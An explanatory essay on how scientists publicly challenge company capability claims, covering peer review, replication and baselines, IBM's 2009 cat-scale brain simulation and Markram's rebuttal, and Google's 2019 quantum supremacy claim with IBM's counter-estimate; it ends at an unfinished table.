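# Scientists' public rebuttals of company capability claims, from IBM's cat-scale brain to frontier AI

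## How company capability claims get challenged in public

A capability claim is a company's public statement that its system can do a specific thing, often with a number attached, such as a speed, a test score or a count of simulated brain cells. Companies often publish these claims before anyone outside has checked them. The first serious check is sometimes a rebuttal, which is a public argument that the claim is false, exaggerated or unsupported by the evidence given. Many rebuttals come from rivals who compete with the company for customers, funding, credit or priority. In 2009, for example, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who ran his own brain simulation project, called IBM's cat-scale brain simulation a hoax in an open letter, as IEEE Spectrum recounted in *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009).

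Between 2009 and 2026, scientists publicly disputed companies' capability claims in brain simulation, quantum computing and AI. The technical issues differ considerably, but the same five questions apply to each dispute: what the company claimed, how critics tested the claim, how the company answered, what changed afterwards, and what the critics lost by challenging it.

### How a claim reaches the public

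The easiest way to announce a result is a press release or blog post, which nobody outside the company needs to see in advance. Posts about AI models often include a chart of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Some of these posts give little detail on how the company ran the tests. Journal papers go through peer review, in which editors send the manuscript to a few specialists, who criticise it and advise on whether to publish. A preprint is a paper posted publicly before peer review, so specialists can read the method at once, though nobody has vetted it.

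Companies often publish a paper and a press release on the same day, and the headline claim can go beyond what the paper's reviewers checked. In February 2025 Microsoft published a paper in *Nature* alongside a press release about the first chip to run on topological qubits, a theorised building block for quantum computers that should make far fewer errors than existing ones. Matteo Rini reported in *Microsoft's Claim of a Topological Qubit Faces Tough Questions* that the press release went beyond the reviewed material. According to Physics World, *Nature*'s editors had added a disclaimer to the file of reviewers' reports, writing that the results "do not represent evidence for the presence of Majorana zero modes", the physical states on which such a qubit depends. The reviewers had checked a set of device measurements, which is much less than checking a working qubit.

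Peer review can also come too late to affect how the public first reacts to a claim. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 language model in January 2025 with a preprint, and the US stock market plunged that month. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* in September. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In response to reviewers, the team toned down human-like descriptions of the model and said more about its safety and the kinds of data behind it. Much of the excitement in January had been about low cost, but DeepSeek didn't disclose what it had spent on training R1 until the September paper's supplementary material. It had spent $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the underlying model. How the model works through a reasoning problem was still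 unclear after the review, according to Science News's *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*.

Peer review does not usually involve running anything either. Reviewers seldom have the data or the code, and would not have time to go through them, according to *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a commentary on errors in published statistics. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on scholarly publishing, describes an experiment in which researchers planted nine major errors in each of three papers and gave them to reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. More than 400 reviewers read each paper, and on average they caught about three of the nine errors. Reviewers in physics or computing may do better or worse, but they too mostly judge a written account of a machine they have never used.

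### What each kind of rebuttal can show

An open letter is the fastest rebuttal because it requires no data and nobody's permission. It suits cases where the company's wording is at fault and a specialist can explain why the system does not fit the name the company gave it. But a letter adds no measurements, so readers who cannot follow the technical argument have only the author's standing to go on.

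Critics can challenge a claim by recalculating the published figures. *A tragedy of errors* (Allison and colleagues, 2016) gives examples from obesity and nutrition research. One paper on fast food and children's weight used a mathematical model that overstated the effect more than tenfold, and its authors retracted it after Allison and others wrote to the journal. Elsewhere the group found probabilities greater than 1, and adults whose average height had changed by about 7 centimetres in eight weeks. They spotted most errors simply by reading the paper. Disputes over quantum computers are often about how long an ordinary computer would need for the same task. Recalculating that time can expose a bad estimate, but the new figure is also an estimate until someone runs the computation.

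Many capability claims compare a new system with an existing method, called the baseline, and so depend on which baseline the company or its researchers use and how they run it. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined programs that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. They looked for two faults in the comparisons. The first was timing a very accurate standard solver against a less accurate learned one, which is unfair because the standard solver could also run faster, even by orders of magnitude, at lower accuracy. The second was choosing a slow standard method when specialists know a much quicker one. Of 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 had at least one of these faults, and the articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains. McGreivy and Hakim then re-ran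 ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, which beat the machine-learning solver in seven.

That is strong evidence about one area of computational physics, and a good reason to ask about the baseline first whenever a claimed speed-up is very large. A better baseline removes the new system's claimed lead but doesn't invalidate the system's own measurements, and its makers may regain the lead with the next version. The critic's choice of test deserves scrutiny too. People who introduce a method tend to overrate it, partly because some of them try one data set after another until they find one on which it wins, according to *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012). The paper proposes comparison by people with no stake in the outcome, but a rival who supplies the baseline has one.

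Replication is an independent attempt to obtain a reported result again. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes re-running the original data and code, which it calls reproducibility, from collecting new data with similar methods, which it calls replicability. A single attempt can neither prove nor refute a result. The rate of successful replication also depends on how success is defined. When a large collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies, 36% of the repeats gave statistically significant results. A second team used the same data but counted a success when the original effect fell within the repeat's margin of error, and got 77%. Disagreements over replication can last for years. After the US Department of Energy set a target for hydrogen storage in the mid-1990s, one group reported that carbon nanotubes met it. Some researchers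 failed to repeat the result while others also reported high values, and a review with new measurements did not appear until 2003. Company systems add a practical obstacle, because a critic needs the device or model, or a description complete enough to rebuild it.

The sociologist Harry Collins found a deeper problem, which he named the experimenter's regress. Collins, who spent decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, restates the argument in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2018). He argues that experiments depend on skills that no written method fully conveys, so the only reliable sign that someone did one properly is that it gave the right result. When the right result is itself in dispute, that sign is useless, and each side can go on calling the other's work incompetent. On this account, Joe Weber's early claims to have seen the waves failed partly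 because certain scientists worked hard to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent. In a note on his book *Changing Order*, Collins denies ever having argued that replication is impossible, and adds that Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept a calibration of the detectors with electrostatic pulses.

When a model fails a critic's test, the company can reply that the critic used the wrong settings, and it may well be right. Both sides have less room to argue if they agree beforehand on the settings and on what counts as a pass.

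Reanalysis of raw data avoids some of this, because the critic works from the company's own measurements. In *Comment on "Interferometric single-shot parity measurement in InAs–Al hybrid devices"* (2025), the physicist Henry Legg used the public data and the reviewers' file from Microsoft's *Nature* paper to dispute the procedure the company had used to tune its device. A reanalysis can show that the data do not support the conclusion, or that they support another one equally well, but not that the effect is absent from the device. It is also limited to the data the company releases. Microsoft's team leader acknowledged to Rini that some relevant information was proprietary. Academic authors can be just as unforthcoming. Allison and colleagues asked for raw data at least twice and received summaries of calculations.

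When a company presents a result as new, a critic can also search the earlier literature. One older paper containing the same result refutes a claim to be first, but it does not show that the system copied the answer or that the answer is wrong. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of novelty, since an earlier paper may have used different terms or been published somewhere obscure.

### Why rivals speak first, and why readers discount them

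The people best able to judge a new machine have usually tried to build one like it. They know which figures look odd, and they may own the equipment to test them. US false advertising law also relies on competitors' knowledge. In 2014 the Supreme Court let the juice maker POM Wonderful sue Coca-Cola over the label of a "pomegranate blueberry" drink that contained less than one percent pomegranate juice. Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion, as quoted by Truth in Advertising, gave as one reason that competitors have detailed knowledge that complements the work of regulators. Rivals also have a motive for weeks of unpaid checking that disinterested experts lack, because they can lose grants, customers or credit to a competitor's false claim.

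The sociologist Robert Merton thought science could put such motives to use. Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, listed "organized skepticism" among the norms of science, meaning that researchers are expected to suspend judgement and examine beliefs by evidence and logic, whatever their temperament. He saw no good evidence that scientists are more honest than other people. He attributed the rarity of fraud to scrutiny by fellow experts, which left competitors little opportunity to get ahead by illicit means. He thought the temptation to mislead grows when scientists deal mainly with lay people, who often cannot tell a spurious scientific claim from a genuine one. A company launching a product is in roughly that position, since its main audience is customers, investors and reporters.

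The same audience has trouble judging the critic. eWeek headlined its 2009 story *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*, so readers learned of the critic's interest before they reached his argument. Under universalism, another of Merton's norms, that interest should not count, because impersonal criteria decide whether a claim is true, whoever makes it. Readers who can repeat the calculation should follow that norm, but others are right to consider the critic's motive as long as they also consider the company's, since the company has at least as much to gain or lose. A rival can reduce readers' suspicion by publishing the code and data behind the rebuttal, so that people with no stake can check it.

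### When a rebuttal has worked, and what it costs

A rebuttal works if the company corrects or withdraws the claim, if later claims become more careful, or if buyers, funders and the press learn of the problem in time to act on it. Being right does not guarantee any of these outcomes, and a partly mistaken rebuttal can still lead a company to publish details it had held back. More careful claims are the hardest outcome to credit to a critic, because a company may change its wording for other reasons.

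It is hard to correct a claim in time when the correction has to go through a journal. Margalida and Colomer (2016), in *Improving the peer-review process and editorial quality*, put the time to a published correction at 233 days for *Nature*, 136 for *Science* and 232 for *PNAS*, although many of those corrections were about minor matters such as figures and author details. Legg posted his comment within weeks of Microsoft's paper, but his peer-reviewed critique appeared in *Nature* later. By then, according to ChannelNews' *Questions Raised Over Microsoft Quantum Computing Claims*, the company was using the research to support plans for a working quantum system by 2029.

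Challenging published research takes time and can cost money, even when no company is involved. Allison and colleagues spent 18 months on errors they found in papers, wrote to authors or journals about more than 25 of them, and stopped because the work took too much of their time. One journal took 11 months to accept a letter and agree to a retraction. Another offered a "discounted" fee of $1,716 to submit a correction of someone else's mistake, and a third asked for about $2,100 to publish a letter. The work also brought less prestige than ordinary research.

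Scientists who challenge a company can face other risks. Those who work for the company, or for an organisation that depends on it, may lose their jobs. Outside researchers may lose access to devices, models or data they need for their own work. A rebuttal that contains an error or looks like envy may damage the critic's reputation. Critics who have signed a confidentiality agreement, or who accuse named people of deception, may face legal action.

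## IBM's cat-scale brain simulation, 2009

IBM announced its simulation on 18 November 2009 at a supercomputing conference in Portland, Oregon. Dharmendra Modha, a computer scientist at the company's Almaden laboratory in California, led the work. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded it through SyNAPSE, a programme to develop electronics modelled on the brain. The long-term goal was a low-power chip, and the simulation let the team test designs on an existing supercomputer before anyone built the chip.

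### What IBM ran

The team's program, C2, simulates a network of neurons, cells that signal to one another in brief electrical pulses called spikes. Modha (2007) explained the method for an earlier, rat-scale version in *FAQs and Summary*. The program updates every neuron at each tick of a simulated clock. When a neuron fires, the program sends a message to each of its synapses, the junctions between neurons. It updates a synapse only when such a message arrives, which saves much computation because each neuron has thousands of synapses and most are idle at any given tick.

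Modha (2009), in *Archives for 2009*, reported that the 2009 simulation had 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses. It ran on Dawn, an IBM Blue Gene/P at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. *The cat is out of the bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) gave slightly different figures. It described one network with 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, wired according to measurements of real brain tissue, and another with 900 million neurons and 9 trillion synapses, wired at random. Both had more synapses than a cat's cortex, the folded outer sheet of its brain, which has almost a billion neurons and a little over six trillion synapses.

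IBM used point neurons, which represent the whole cell as a single point with one voltage. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage, and the neuron fires when it crosses a threshold. Real neurons have long branches, called dendrites, and a signal that arrives far out on a branch may fade or combine with others on its way to the cell body. They also have many kinds of ion channel, the molecular gates that let electric charge through the cell's membrane.

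Henry Markram's Blue Brain project, at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, tried to keep much of this detail. Its models divide a neuron into hundreds of connected compartments that interact electrically, according to *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an excerpt in Scientific American from a book by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung. Markram's laboratory measured the electrical behaviour of many types of neuron in living tissue and built a model for each type.

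IBM's computer had too little memory for that level of detail at cat scale. Dividing 144 terabytes by 8.61 trillion synapses gives about 17 bytes per synapse, with nothing set aside for the neurons or the program. Sixteen bytes hold four 32-bit numbers, enough for a synapse's strength, the neuron it leads to, the signal's delay and perhaps the time of its last signal, but they leave almost no room for the chemistry of a real synapse. Modha had also allotted 16 bytes per synapse for the rat-scale run in 2007, so the amount barely changed as the networks grew.

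| Network | Neurons | Synapses | Memory | Bytes per synapse | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of a mouse cortex, 2006 | 8 million | 52 billion | 1 TB | 19 | 10 |
| Rat cortex, 2007 | 58 million | 461 billion | 8 TB | 17 | 10 |
| 1% of a human cortex, 2009 | 200 million | 1.97 trillion | 32 TB | 16 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Cat cortex, 2009 | 1.62 billion | 8.61 trillion | 144 TB | 17 | 100 to 1,000 |

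All the figures come from Modha except the bytes per synapse, which are the total memory divided by the number of synapses. Each time the team got more memory, it used nearly all of it to simulate a bigger network. With the same memory, more realistic synapses would have limited the team to a network the size of a smaller animal's brain.

The bigger networks also ran more slowly, partly because the 2009 runs used time steps a tenth as long. They ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time, so one second of simulated brain activity took about two to 17 minutes. Elsewhere on the same page, Modha gave a faster figure of 1/83 of real time, or 83 seconds for each simulated second.

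### From the paper to the headlines

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues' central claim was about size; they wrote in their abstract that the simulations "exceed the scale of the cat cortex". They called the neurons "phenomenological", meaning that the equations copy how a neuron fires but not its inner workings. They also acknowledged that the model lacked the cortex's fine detail and that the wiring was a best estimate, according to the Weird Things blog post *ok, so maybe it's not exactly the cat's meow…* (2009).

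In its press release, IBM (2009) kept the word "scale" but called the run "the first near real-time cortical simulation of the brain" to exceed the scale of a cat's cortex. Modha had used "near real-time" in 2007 for the rat-scale network, which ran about ten times slower than real time. IBM used the phrase again for the cat-scale network, although it was roughly another ten times slower, at best. Berkeley Lab (2009), whose researcher Horst Simon co-wrote the paper, used it too. IBM's press release also put the company's long-term ambition, a computer that would match the brain's abilities for perception, action and cognition, before the result.

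Reporters then dropped the word "scale". The technology magazine CRN headlined its story *IBM Simulates A Cat's Brain* (2009) and described a near real-time simulation "of a cat brain". Discover magazine ran the headline *IBM's Billion Neuron Simulation Can Match a Cat's Brainpower* and credited the simulation to BlueMatter, a separate IBM program for mapping the wiring of human brains from scans.

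Modha had tried to prevent this. On the day of the announcement he wrote on his website that "the cat (-scale simulation) does not chase the rat". He added that a demonstration film, in which activity spread through the network in the shape of the IBM logo, did not show the network learning the logo. In 2007 he had asked himself "Is it a Rat Brain?" and answered no. According to IEEE Spectrum, he also corrected every journalist who interviewed him, telling them that it was a cat-scale simulation, not a cat brain.

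The false statement that IBM had simulated a cat's brain therefore came from the press. IBM did make the "near real-time" claim, which its own researcher's figures contradicted the same day. The team also made the misreading easy by naming its networks after animals, since people know cats by their behavior, which neuron and synapse counts don't describe. In his disclaimer, Modha warned against an inference that his own label encouraged, and on the same page he said his field's goal was to "engineer the mind by reverse engineering the brain".

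### Markram's letter

Five days after the announcement, Markram wrote to Bernard Meyerson, IBM's chief technology officer, and sent copies to reporters. The full text, which the GitHub user jbenet (2012) later posted online, has six numbered points.

Markram first objected that IBM's neurons were points with no branches or detailed ion channels, and that its synapses were "totally trivial". This is the letter's best technical objection and is mostly accurate, though IBM had already published the same facts. He went too far in saying that IBM used the simplest equation imaginable. Modha's list of features included neurons that adapt their firing rate and four types of synaptic channel, and Seung, who sided with Markram on realism, ranked IBM's neurons above the simplest models, which only add up weighted inputs. Markram gave no calculation for his claim that the model was missing 99.999% of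 the brain. He also called it a joke that IBM had used spike-timing-dependent plasticity in such a crude model. He had discovered this learning rule, which strengthens or weakens a synapse depending on which of its two neurons fires first.

Markram's second and third points were about computing. He wrote that simulations like this had been around for decades and that his own group had run tens of millions of point neurons as a benchmark four years earlier. He also wrote that several existing programs, including NEST, could do what C2 did on a big enough machine. Someone with time on Dawn could have tested this, but Markram offered no such run, and tens of millions of neurons is far short of C2's 1.6 billion. Ben Chandler, a doctoral student at Boston University, told IEEE Spectrum that he didn't think other programs could handle 147,000 processors or 144 terabytes. He was impressed that the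 workload varied by only 0.3 percent across the machine. His university was a subcontractor to IBM's competitors in SyNAPSE, so he had no obvious reason to flatter IBM. But he was giving an opinion, and nobody in the dispute produced a measurement.

In his fourth and fifth points, Markram wrote that the model was "light years away from a cat brain" and less complex than an ant's brain, and that no qualified neuroscientist would disagree. He was right if the test is behaviour, since nobody in 2009 had simulated even a fruit fly reacting to sugar water. But he named no measure of complexity that would rank the model below an ant's brain, and IBM had claimed only that its model had a certain number of parts.

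Markram made two complaints in his sixth point. He wrote that Modha did not understand the term "reverse engineering". This complaint has some merit, because IBM took its neuron equations from a general-purpose model rather than deriving them from a cat's cells. Markram also suggested that Modha had copied Blue Brain's progression from mouse to human to benefit from that project's publicity. This second complaint is about credit and has no bearing on the quality of the simulation.

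Much of the rest was abuse. Markram misspelled Modha's name throughout, put "researcher" in quotation marks and twice spoke of stringing Modha up by the toes. The words "hoax" and "scam" are more serious because they accuse Modha of intending to deceive. Markram did not mention the disclaimers of 2007 and 2009, which are strong evidence against that charge. He also did not mention speed, the point on which IBM's wording was easiest to disprove. The subject would have been awkward for him, since Blue Brain also ran far slower than real time.

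Markram had several reasons to want IBM's claim to fail. Blue Brain began in 2005 as a joint project with IBM, which wanted to show off its Blue Gene/L supercomputer, and Markram still ran his models on IBM hardware. According to Seung, relations soured when Modha started a competing project inside the company. Markram said he had already complained to Meyerson about the mouse-scale simulation. Earlier in 2009, Markram had promised in a lecture to simulate a human brain within ten years, while Modha was forecasting a human-scale simulation for 2019. Both men were promising the public much the same thing by the same date, but only Markram's project depended on people believing that the fine detail was essential.

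### The replies

IBM stood by the work. *IBM's Pat Goldberg Memorial Best Paper Award* (Modha, 2010) reports that in July 2010 the company chose the paper as one of its best of the year, from more than 145 that its researchers had submitted. The award citation repeated the claim that the team was the first to simulate a cortex at the scale of a cat's. It mostly praised how the program used the machine to its limits, and it did not address how realistic the neurons were.

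Markram had also written that it was "beyond belief" for the paper to win the Gordon Bell Prize, which the Association for Computing Machinery had awarded it four days before his letter. When readers wanted the judges to take the prize back, IEEE Spectrum pointed out that it is for achievement in high-performance computing. The paper had good evidence of that achievement. For example, the team had shown that the running time stayed nearly constant when it enlarged the network and the machine together. Computer scientists agree on how to measure this kind of scaling, but neuroscientists had no agreed way to measure how much a network resembles a brain.

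Seung used this gap to criticize Markram. In the Scientific American excerpt, he wrote that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and claim that the result is like a brain, and he asked how people could know that Markram wasn't a scammer too. He credited Blue Brain with realistic neurons but argued that it lacked "a well-defined criterion for judging success". One could eventually ask whether a simulated brain behaves indistinguishably from a real one, but that test is useless while the simulation is still far from matching a real brain, and the project had no other way to tell if it was heading in the right direction.

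Seung added that Blue Brain's wiring was largely guesswork. Nobody had mapped the connections of any cortex, so Markram's team assumed that neurons link up by chance wherever their branches touch, and biologists had already found exceptions to that rule. Seung's book is about the importance of such wiring maps, so he had a stake in this second objection. His first objection, about success, does not depend on the second and applies equally to IBM's claims about the brain.

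The underlying scientific disagreement was about how much detail a brain model needs. Modha's team argued that neurons communicate by spikes, so a network that reproduced the brain's pattern of spikes would be a sufficient model. Markram thought that the details inside the neuron also mattered. Jim Olds, a neuroscientist at George Mason University, told IEEE Spectrum that the field had no basic theory to settle the question, and that the essential unit might be smaller than the neuron. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* suggested that a direct comparison of the two models might have helped. It described the activity in both as closer to sleep or epilepsy than to anything a cat does, since neither model had senses or muscles to control. Markram had shown that IBM's model left a lot out, but neither he nor Blue Brain's results had shown that including it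 would bring a simulation closer to a working brain.

### What changed, and what didn't

Two years after Markram's letter, Fischetti (2011), in *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain*, still told Scientific American's readers that IBM had completely simulated the brains of a mouse, a rat and a cat. IBM's paper kept its prize. When Markram wrote, DARPA had just granted IBM and its university partners $16.1 million for the next phase, and it added $21 million in August 2011.

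Modha's language became more modest. By late 2011 he was saying, "We're not trying to replicate the brain. That's impossible." The quotation comes from a New York Times article that the news site Innovation Toronto reposted in part as *The physical limits of conventional computer designs are within sight*. The reporter noted that neuroscientists had criticised IBM's claims as exaggerated, but Modha attributed the change to the normal narrowing of a research project. Markram probably deserves little credit for it, because Modha had denied building a rat brain two years before the letter, and by 2011 his team had real chips to talk about.

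The first of those chips had 256 artificial neurons and could learn to play the video game Pong, Piore reports in *The Quest to Build a Silicon Brain*. TrueNorth, which the team described in *Science* in 2014, had a million. NorthPole, which followed in 2023, is designed to run AI models efficiently and has little connection to simulating animals. Modha writes in *About Me* that by the time he left IBM in July 2026, the project had received more than $225 million in US defence funding since 2008.

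Modha had written that a near real-time simulation at human scale "may become possible" in 2019 on a computer with a specified speed and memory. His team reached that scale in 2012 with a network of 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses (Modha 2012), compared with roughly 100 trillion synapses in an adult human brain. But the simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time, so one simulated second took almost 26 minutes. Near real-time speed at human scale had still not been achieved by 2019. Around then, researchers still considered it an achievement to simulate the tissue beneath a single square millimetre of cortex in real time. IBM's largest brain-inspired computer that year had 64 million neurons in hardware (Modha 2019), slightly more than the rat-scale simulation of 2007. By then IBM was itself disputing Google's claim that its quantum computer had outperformed every ordinary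 computer.

Markram also missed his own ten-year target. The letter did him little visible harm. His relations with IBM reached a new low, but in January 2013 the European Commission chose his Human Brain Project, which grew out of Blue Brain, for funding of about €1 billion over ten years. In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter against the project, and hundreds more signed later. The signatories objected that its approach was too narrow, that its leaders had cut cognitive neuroscience from the core plan for the next phase, and that its management was not transparent. They asked for an independent review and threatened to boycott the project's partner funding. A mediation committee largely agreed with them, and in early 2015 the project dissolved the three-member executive committee on which Markram sat. The project ended in 2023 without having simulated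 a human brain.

The critics of 2014 had advantages that Markram lacked in 2009. There were hundreds of them, and they made a specific request to the body paying for the work. Markram had sent his complaint to an IBM executive, who had little to gain from disowning the company's prizewinning team.

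## Google's quantum supremacy claim and IBM's reply, 2019

Ten years after scientists criticized its cat-scale simulation, IBM criticized a claim by Google. In September 2019 a paper by Google's quantum computing team appeared briefly on a NASA server. It claimed quantum supremacy, the point at which a quantum device does a computation that no ordinary computer can do in practical time. *Nature* published the paper on 23 October. The same day Martinis and Boixo (2019), in *Quantum Supremacy Using a Programmable Superconducting Processor*, announced on Google's research blog that the company's Sycamore chip had taken 200 seconds to finish a task that would take the world's fastest supercomputer 10,000 years. That supercomputer was Summit, an IBM machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. IBM also had its own 53-qubit quantum processor, so it was Google's rival in both conventional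 and quantum computing.

### Qubits, random circuits and the score

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. The state of a qubit, its quantum equivalent, consists of two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, and the squared size of each amplitude is the probability of that result. Two qubits together have four amplitudes, for the results 00, 01, 10 and 11, and each additional qubit doubles the number. Fifty-three qubits have 2^53 amplitudes, or about nine quadrillion. Nobody can read them all out, because a measurement gives a single string of 53 zeros and ones and destroys the rest of the state.

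A quantum program, or circuit, is a sequence of gates, which are operations on one or two qubits at a time. Amplitudes can reinforce or cancel each other, so some strings are much more likely than others. In random circuit sampling, researchers pick the gates at random, run the circuit many times and collect the strings. The task has little practical use, but Google chose it because random gates have no structure that an ordinary computer could use as a shortcut. Sycamore's hardest circuits had 20 cycles, each with a random gate on every qubit followed by two-qubit gates on neighbouring pairs. Each circuit had 1,113 one-qubit gates and 430 two-qubit gates.

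Google AI Quantum and collaborators (2019), in *Supplementary Information for "Quantum Supremacy Using a Programmable Superconducting Processor"*, compare the pattern of likely and unlikely strings to the speckles in laser light. Errors in the device blur the pattern. To measure how much of it remained, the team used a score called linear cross-entropy. For a circuit with n qubits and k measured strings, x₁ to xₖ, the score is

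F = (2ⁿ / k) × [P(x₁) + P(x₂) + … + P(xₖ)] − 1

where P(x) is the probability that an error-free quantum computer would produce the string x. An ordinary computer has to calculate these probabilities.

Suppose a two-qubit circuit should produce its four strings with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1. A device that outputs pure noise produces all four equally often, so the average of P is 0.25 and the score is 4 × 0.25 − 1 = 0. A perfect device produces the more likely strings more often, which raises the average to 0.345 and the score to 0.38. For large random circuits, a perfect device scores about 1. However, a weakness of the score is that cheating can raise it above a perfect device's. In the two-qubit example, returning only the most likely string would score 1.

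Sycamore scored about 0.002 on its hardest circuits, so roughly one string in 500 carried the signal and the rest were noise. The score is this low because small errors accumulate across the circuit. Kalai, Shoham and Voelkmann (2025), in *Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments*, report that Google gave them average error rates of 0.93% for each two-qubit gate, including the neighbouring one-qubit gates, and 3.8% for reading out each qubit. The chance that all 430 two-qubit gates work is 0.9907^430, or 1.8%, and the chance of reading all 53 qubits correctly is 0.962^53, or 12.8%. Multiplying the two gives 0.23%, or about 0.002. The team needed a very large sample to detect so weak a signal, and Sycamore produced a million strings in 200 seconds.

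### Where the 10,000 years came from

Google had to show that Sycamore's strings were as good as it claimed and that an ordinary computer would need 10,000 years to match them. It could not score the hardest circuits, because that required calculating P(x), which it considered infeasible. The team instead scored hundreds of easier circuits, with fewer qubits or some gates removed, and assumed that the hardest ones would follow the same trend.

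The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, wrote that this was his biggest complaint. He said in *Quantum Supremacy: The Gloves Are Off* that his review led the team to add a smaller speed-up that it had verified directly. The speed-up came from simplified 53-qubit circuits, which a million ordinary processor cores could sample in 130 seconds.

The 10,000-year figure was also an extrapolation. The simplest way to simulate a quantum computer is to store every amplitude and update them all after each gate. Google judged that 2^53 amplitudes would not fit in Summit's working memory, so it estimated the running time of a different algorithm, which needs less memory but far more calculation. The estimate therefore applied to one algorithm and did not rule out a faster one.

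The team already had reason to be careful. According to Kalai, Rinott and Shoham's *Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (2022), it had planned to use a different arrangement of two-qubit gates, but switched to a harder one in May 2019 after finding a fast way to simulate the original. The change was legitimate, since the aim was to find a task beyond ordinary computers. But the team ran its final experiment in June, only weeks after the switch and before outsiders had a chance to look for faster ways to simulate the new arrangement.

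### IBM's estimate

IBM replied on 21 October, two days before *Nature* published Google's paper (Fortune, 2019). Its scientists pointed out that Google had overlooked Summit's disks. In *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits*, Pednault, Gunnels and colleagues (2019) planned to store every amplitude on those disks. At 8 bytes each, 2^53 amplitudes take up 64 pebibytes (about 72 petabytes), and Summit had 250 pebibytes of disk space.

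Disks are much slower than working memory, so IBM planned to use them as rarely as possible. Summit would divide the amplitudes into 256 slices, each small enough for working memory. It would run each slice through the first part of the circuit and write the result to disk. It would then read the amplitudes back in 256 different slices, grouped by other qubits, to apply gates that were awkward under the first grouping. A 20-cycle circuit would need three writes and two reads of the entire state, at about nine hours each. These transfers accounted for 1.9 of the estimated 2.55 days. Moving data between processors would take another half day, and the calculation itself only about four hours.

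IBM did not run this simulation, and Pednault and colleagues said so in their introduction. They took the calculating speed from a published 45-qubit simulation on another supercomputer and scaled it up to Summit. The disk and network speeds came from IBM's internal tests. IBM's blog post *On "Quantum Supremacy"* nevertheless called 2.5 days a "conservative, worst-case estimate". That was too confident, because nobody had tried the plan at full scale and a worst case would have to allow for faults and slower disks than expected.

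IBM's estimate of 2.55 days did not need to be accurate to refute Google's figure of 10,000 years, which is about 1.4 million times as long. If IBM had been wrong by a factor of 100, the job would still have taken less than a year. Aaronson saw little reason to doubt the analysis, and several other experts told Quanta Magazine (2019) that IBM was probably right. IBM's simulation would also have been more accurate than Sycamore, because it would have computed every amplitude almost exactly, whereas most of Sycamore's strings were noise.

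IBM also objected to the word "supremacy". The physicist John Preskill introduced the term in 2012 for the point at which quantum computers can do things that ordinary computers can't, and IBM argued that Google had not reached it. IBM added that the word encouraged hype, recalled white supremacy and would mislead the public into thinking quantum computers were better at everything. These complaints about language are reasonable, but they have no bearing on how long the simulation would take.

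### Google's answer

Google at first stood by its estimate of 10,000 years. It also pointed out that it had predicted more efficient simulations in its paper, and had expected larger quantum processors to consistently outpace them. Brooks Foxen, a graduate student on the team, likewise told Signal Integrity Journal that better hardware and algorithms would probably reduce the figure. This was a fair defence of the experiment, but it did little to support the 10,000-year estimate, because IBM's method needed no new hardware and relied on disks that were already part of the machine Google had named.

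Google's better argument was the gap that remained even by IBM's estimate. Two and a half days is about 1,100 times as long as 200 seconds, and by Aaronson's count IBM's method needed some 40 billion times as many elementary operations. The method would also run out of disk space on slightly larger circuits. Adding cycles lengthens the run only in proportion, but each added qubit doubles the storage needed. A 54-qubit circuit needs 128 pebibytes, a 55-qubit circuit needs 256, which is more than Summit had, and a 60-qubit circuit would need 33 times Summit's capacity.

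Aaronson was not a neutral judge, because he had helped devise the algorithm that Google used for its estimate and planned to use this kind of experiment himself. But IBM didn't dispute that the computing resources its method needs grow exponentially with the number of qubits. Nautilus reported that the remaining disagreement was largely about the word "practical". If a computation that monopolises the world's largest computer for days counts as practical, IBM had disproved supremacy, at least on paper.

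### Simulations that people ran

Other researchers soon found methods that did not need Summit's disks. In early 2021, Feng Pan and Pan Zhang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences used 60 graphics processors (GPUs) for about five days to produce a million strings that scored far above Sycamore's. But as Aaronson explained in *Another Axe Swung at the Sycamore*, the strings all agreed on about 20 of their bits. Sycamore's strings were independent, so the two tasks were different.

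Later that year, Pan, Chen and Zhang removed this objection in *Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits* (2021), which appeared in a journal in 2022. They treated the circuit as a tensor network, in which each gate is a small table of numbers, and multiplied the tables together in an order chosen to save work. Because Sycamore made errors, they could also accept a less accurate simulation. Cutting a connection in the network greatly reduces the computation but halves the fidelity, a measure of how closely the result matches the ideal one. Eight cuts reduced it to 1/256, and a further approximation left about 0.0037, which would be useless for most purposes but was better than Sycamore's 0.002. The run took about 15 hours on 512 GPUs and produced just over a million independent strings.

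The simulation was still some 270 times slower than Sycamore. Pan and colleagues estimated that a newer supercomputer might need only a few dozen seconds, though they did not have one to test this on. Summit had more than 27,000 GPUs of the type they used. Their simulation consisted of 65,536 separate pieces that took about seven minutes each, so in theory Summit could have finished in roughly 20 minutes. For 2019 hardware, the 10,000-year estimate was too long by a factor of more than 100 million, although this method would still have been slower than Sycamore.

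| | Machine | Output | Time | Did anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
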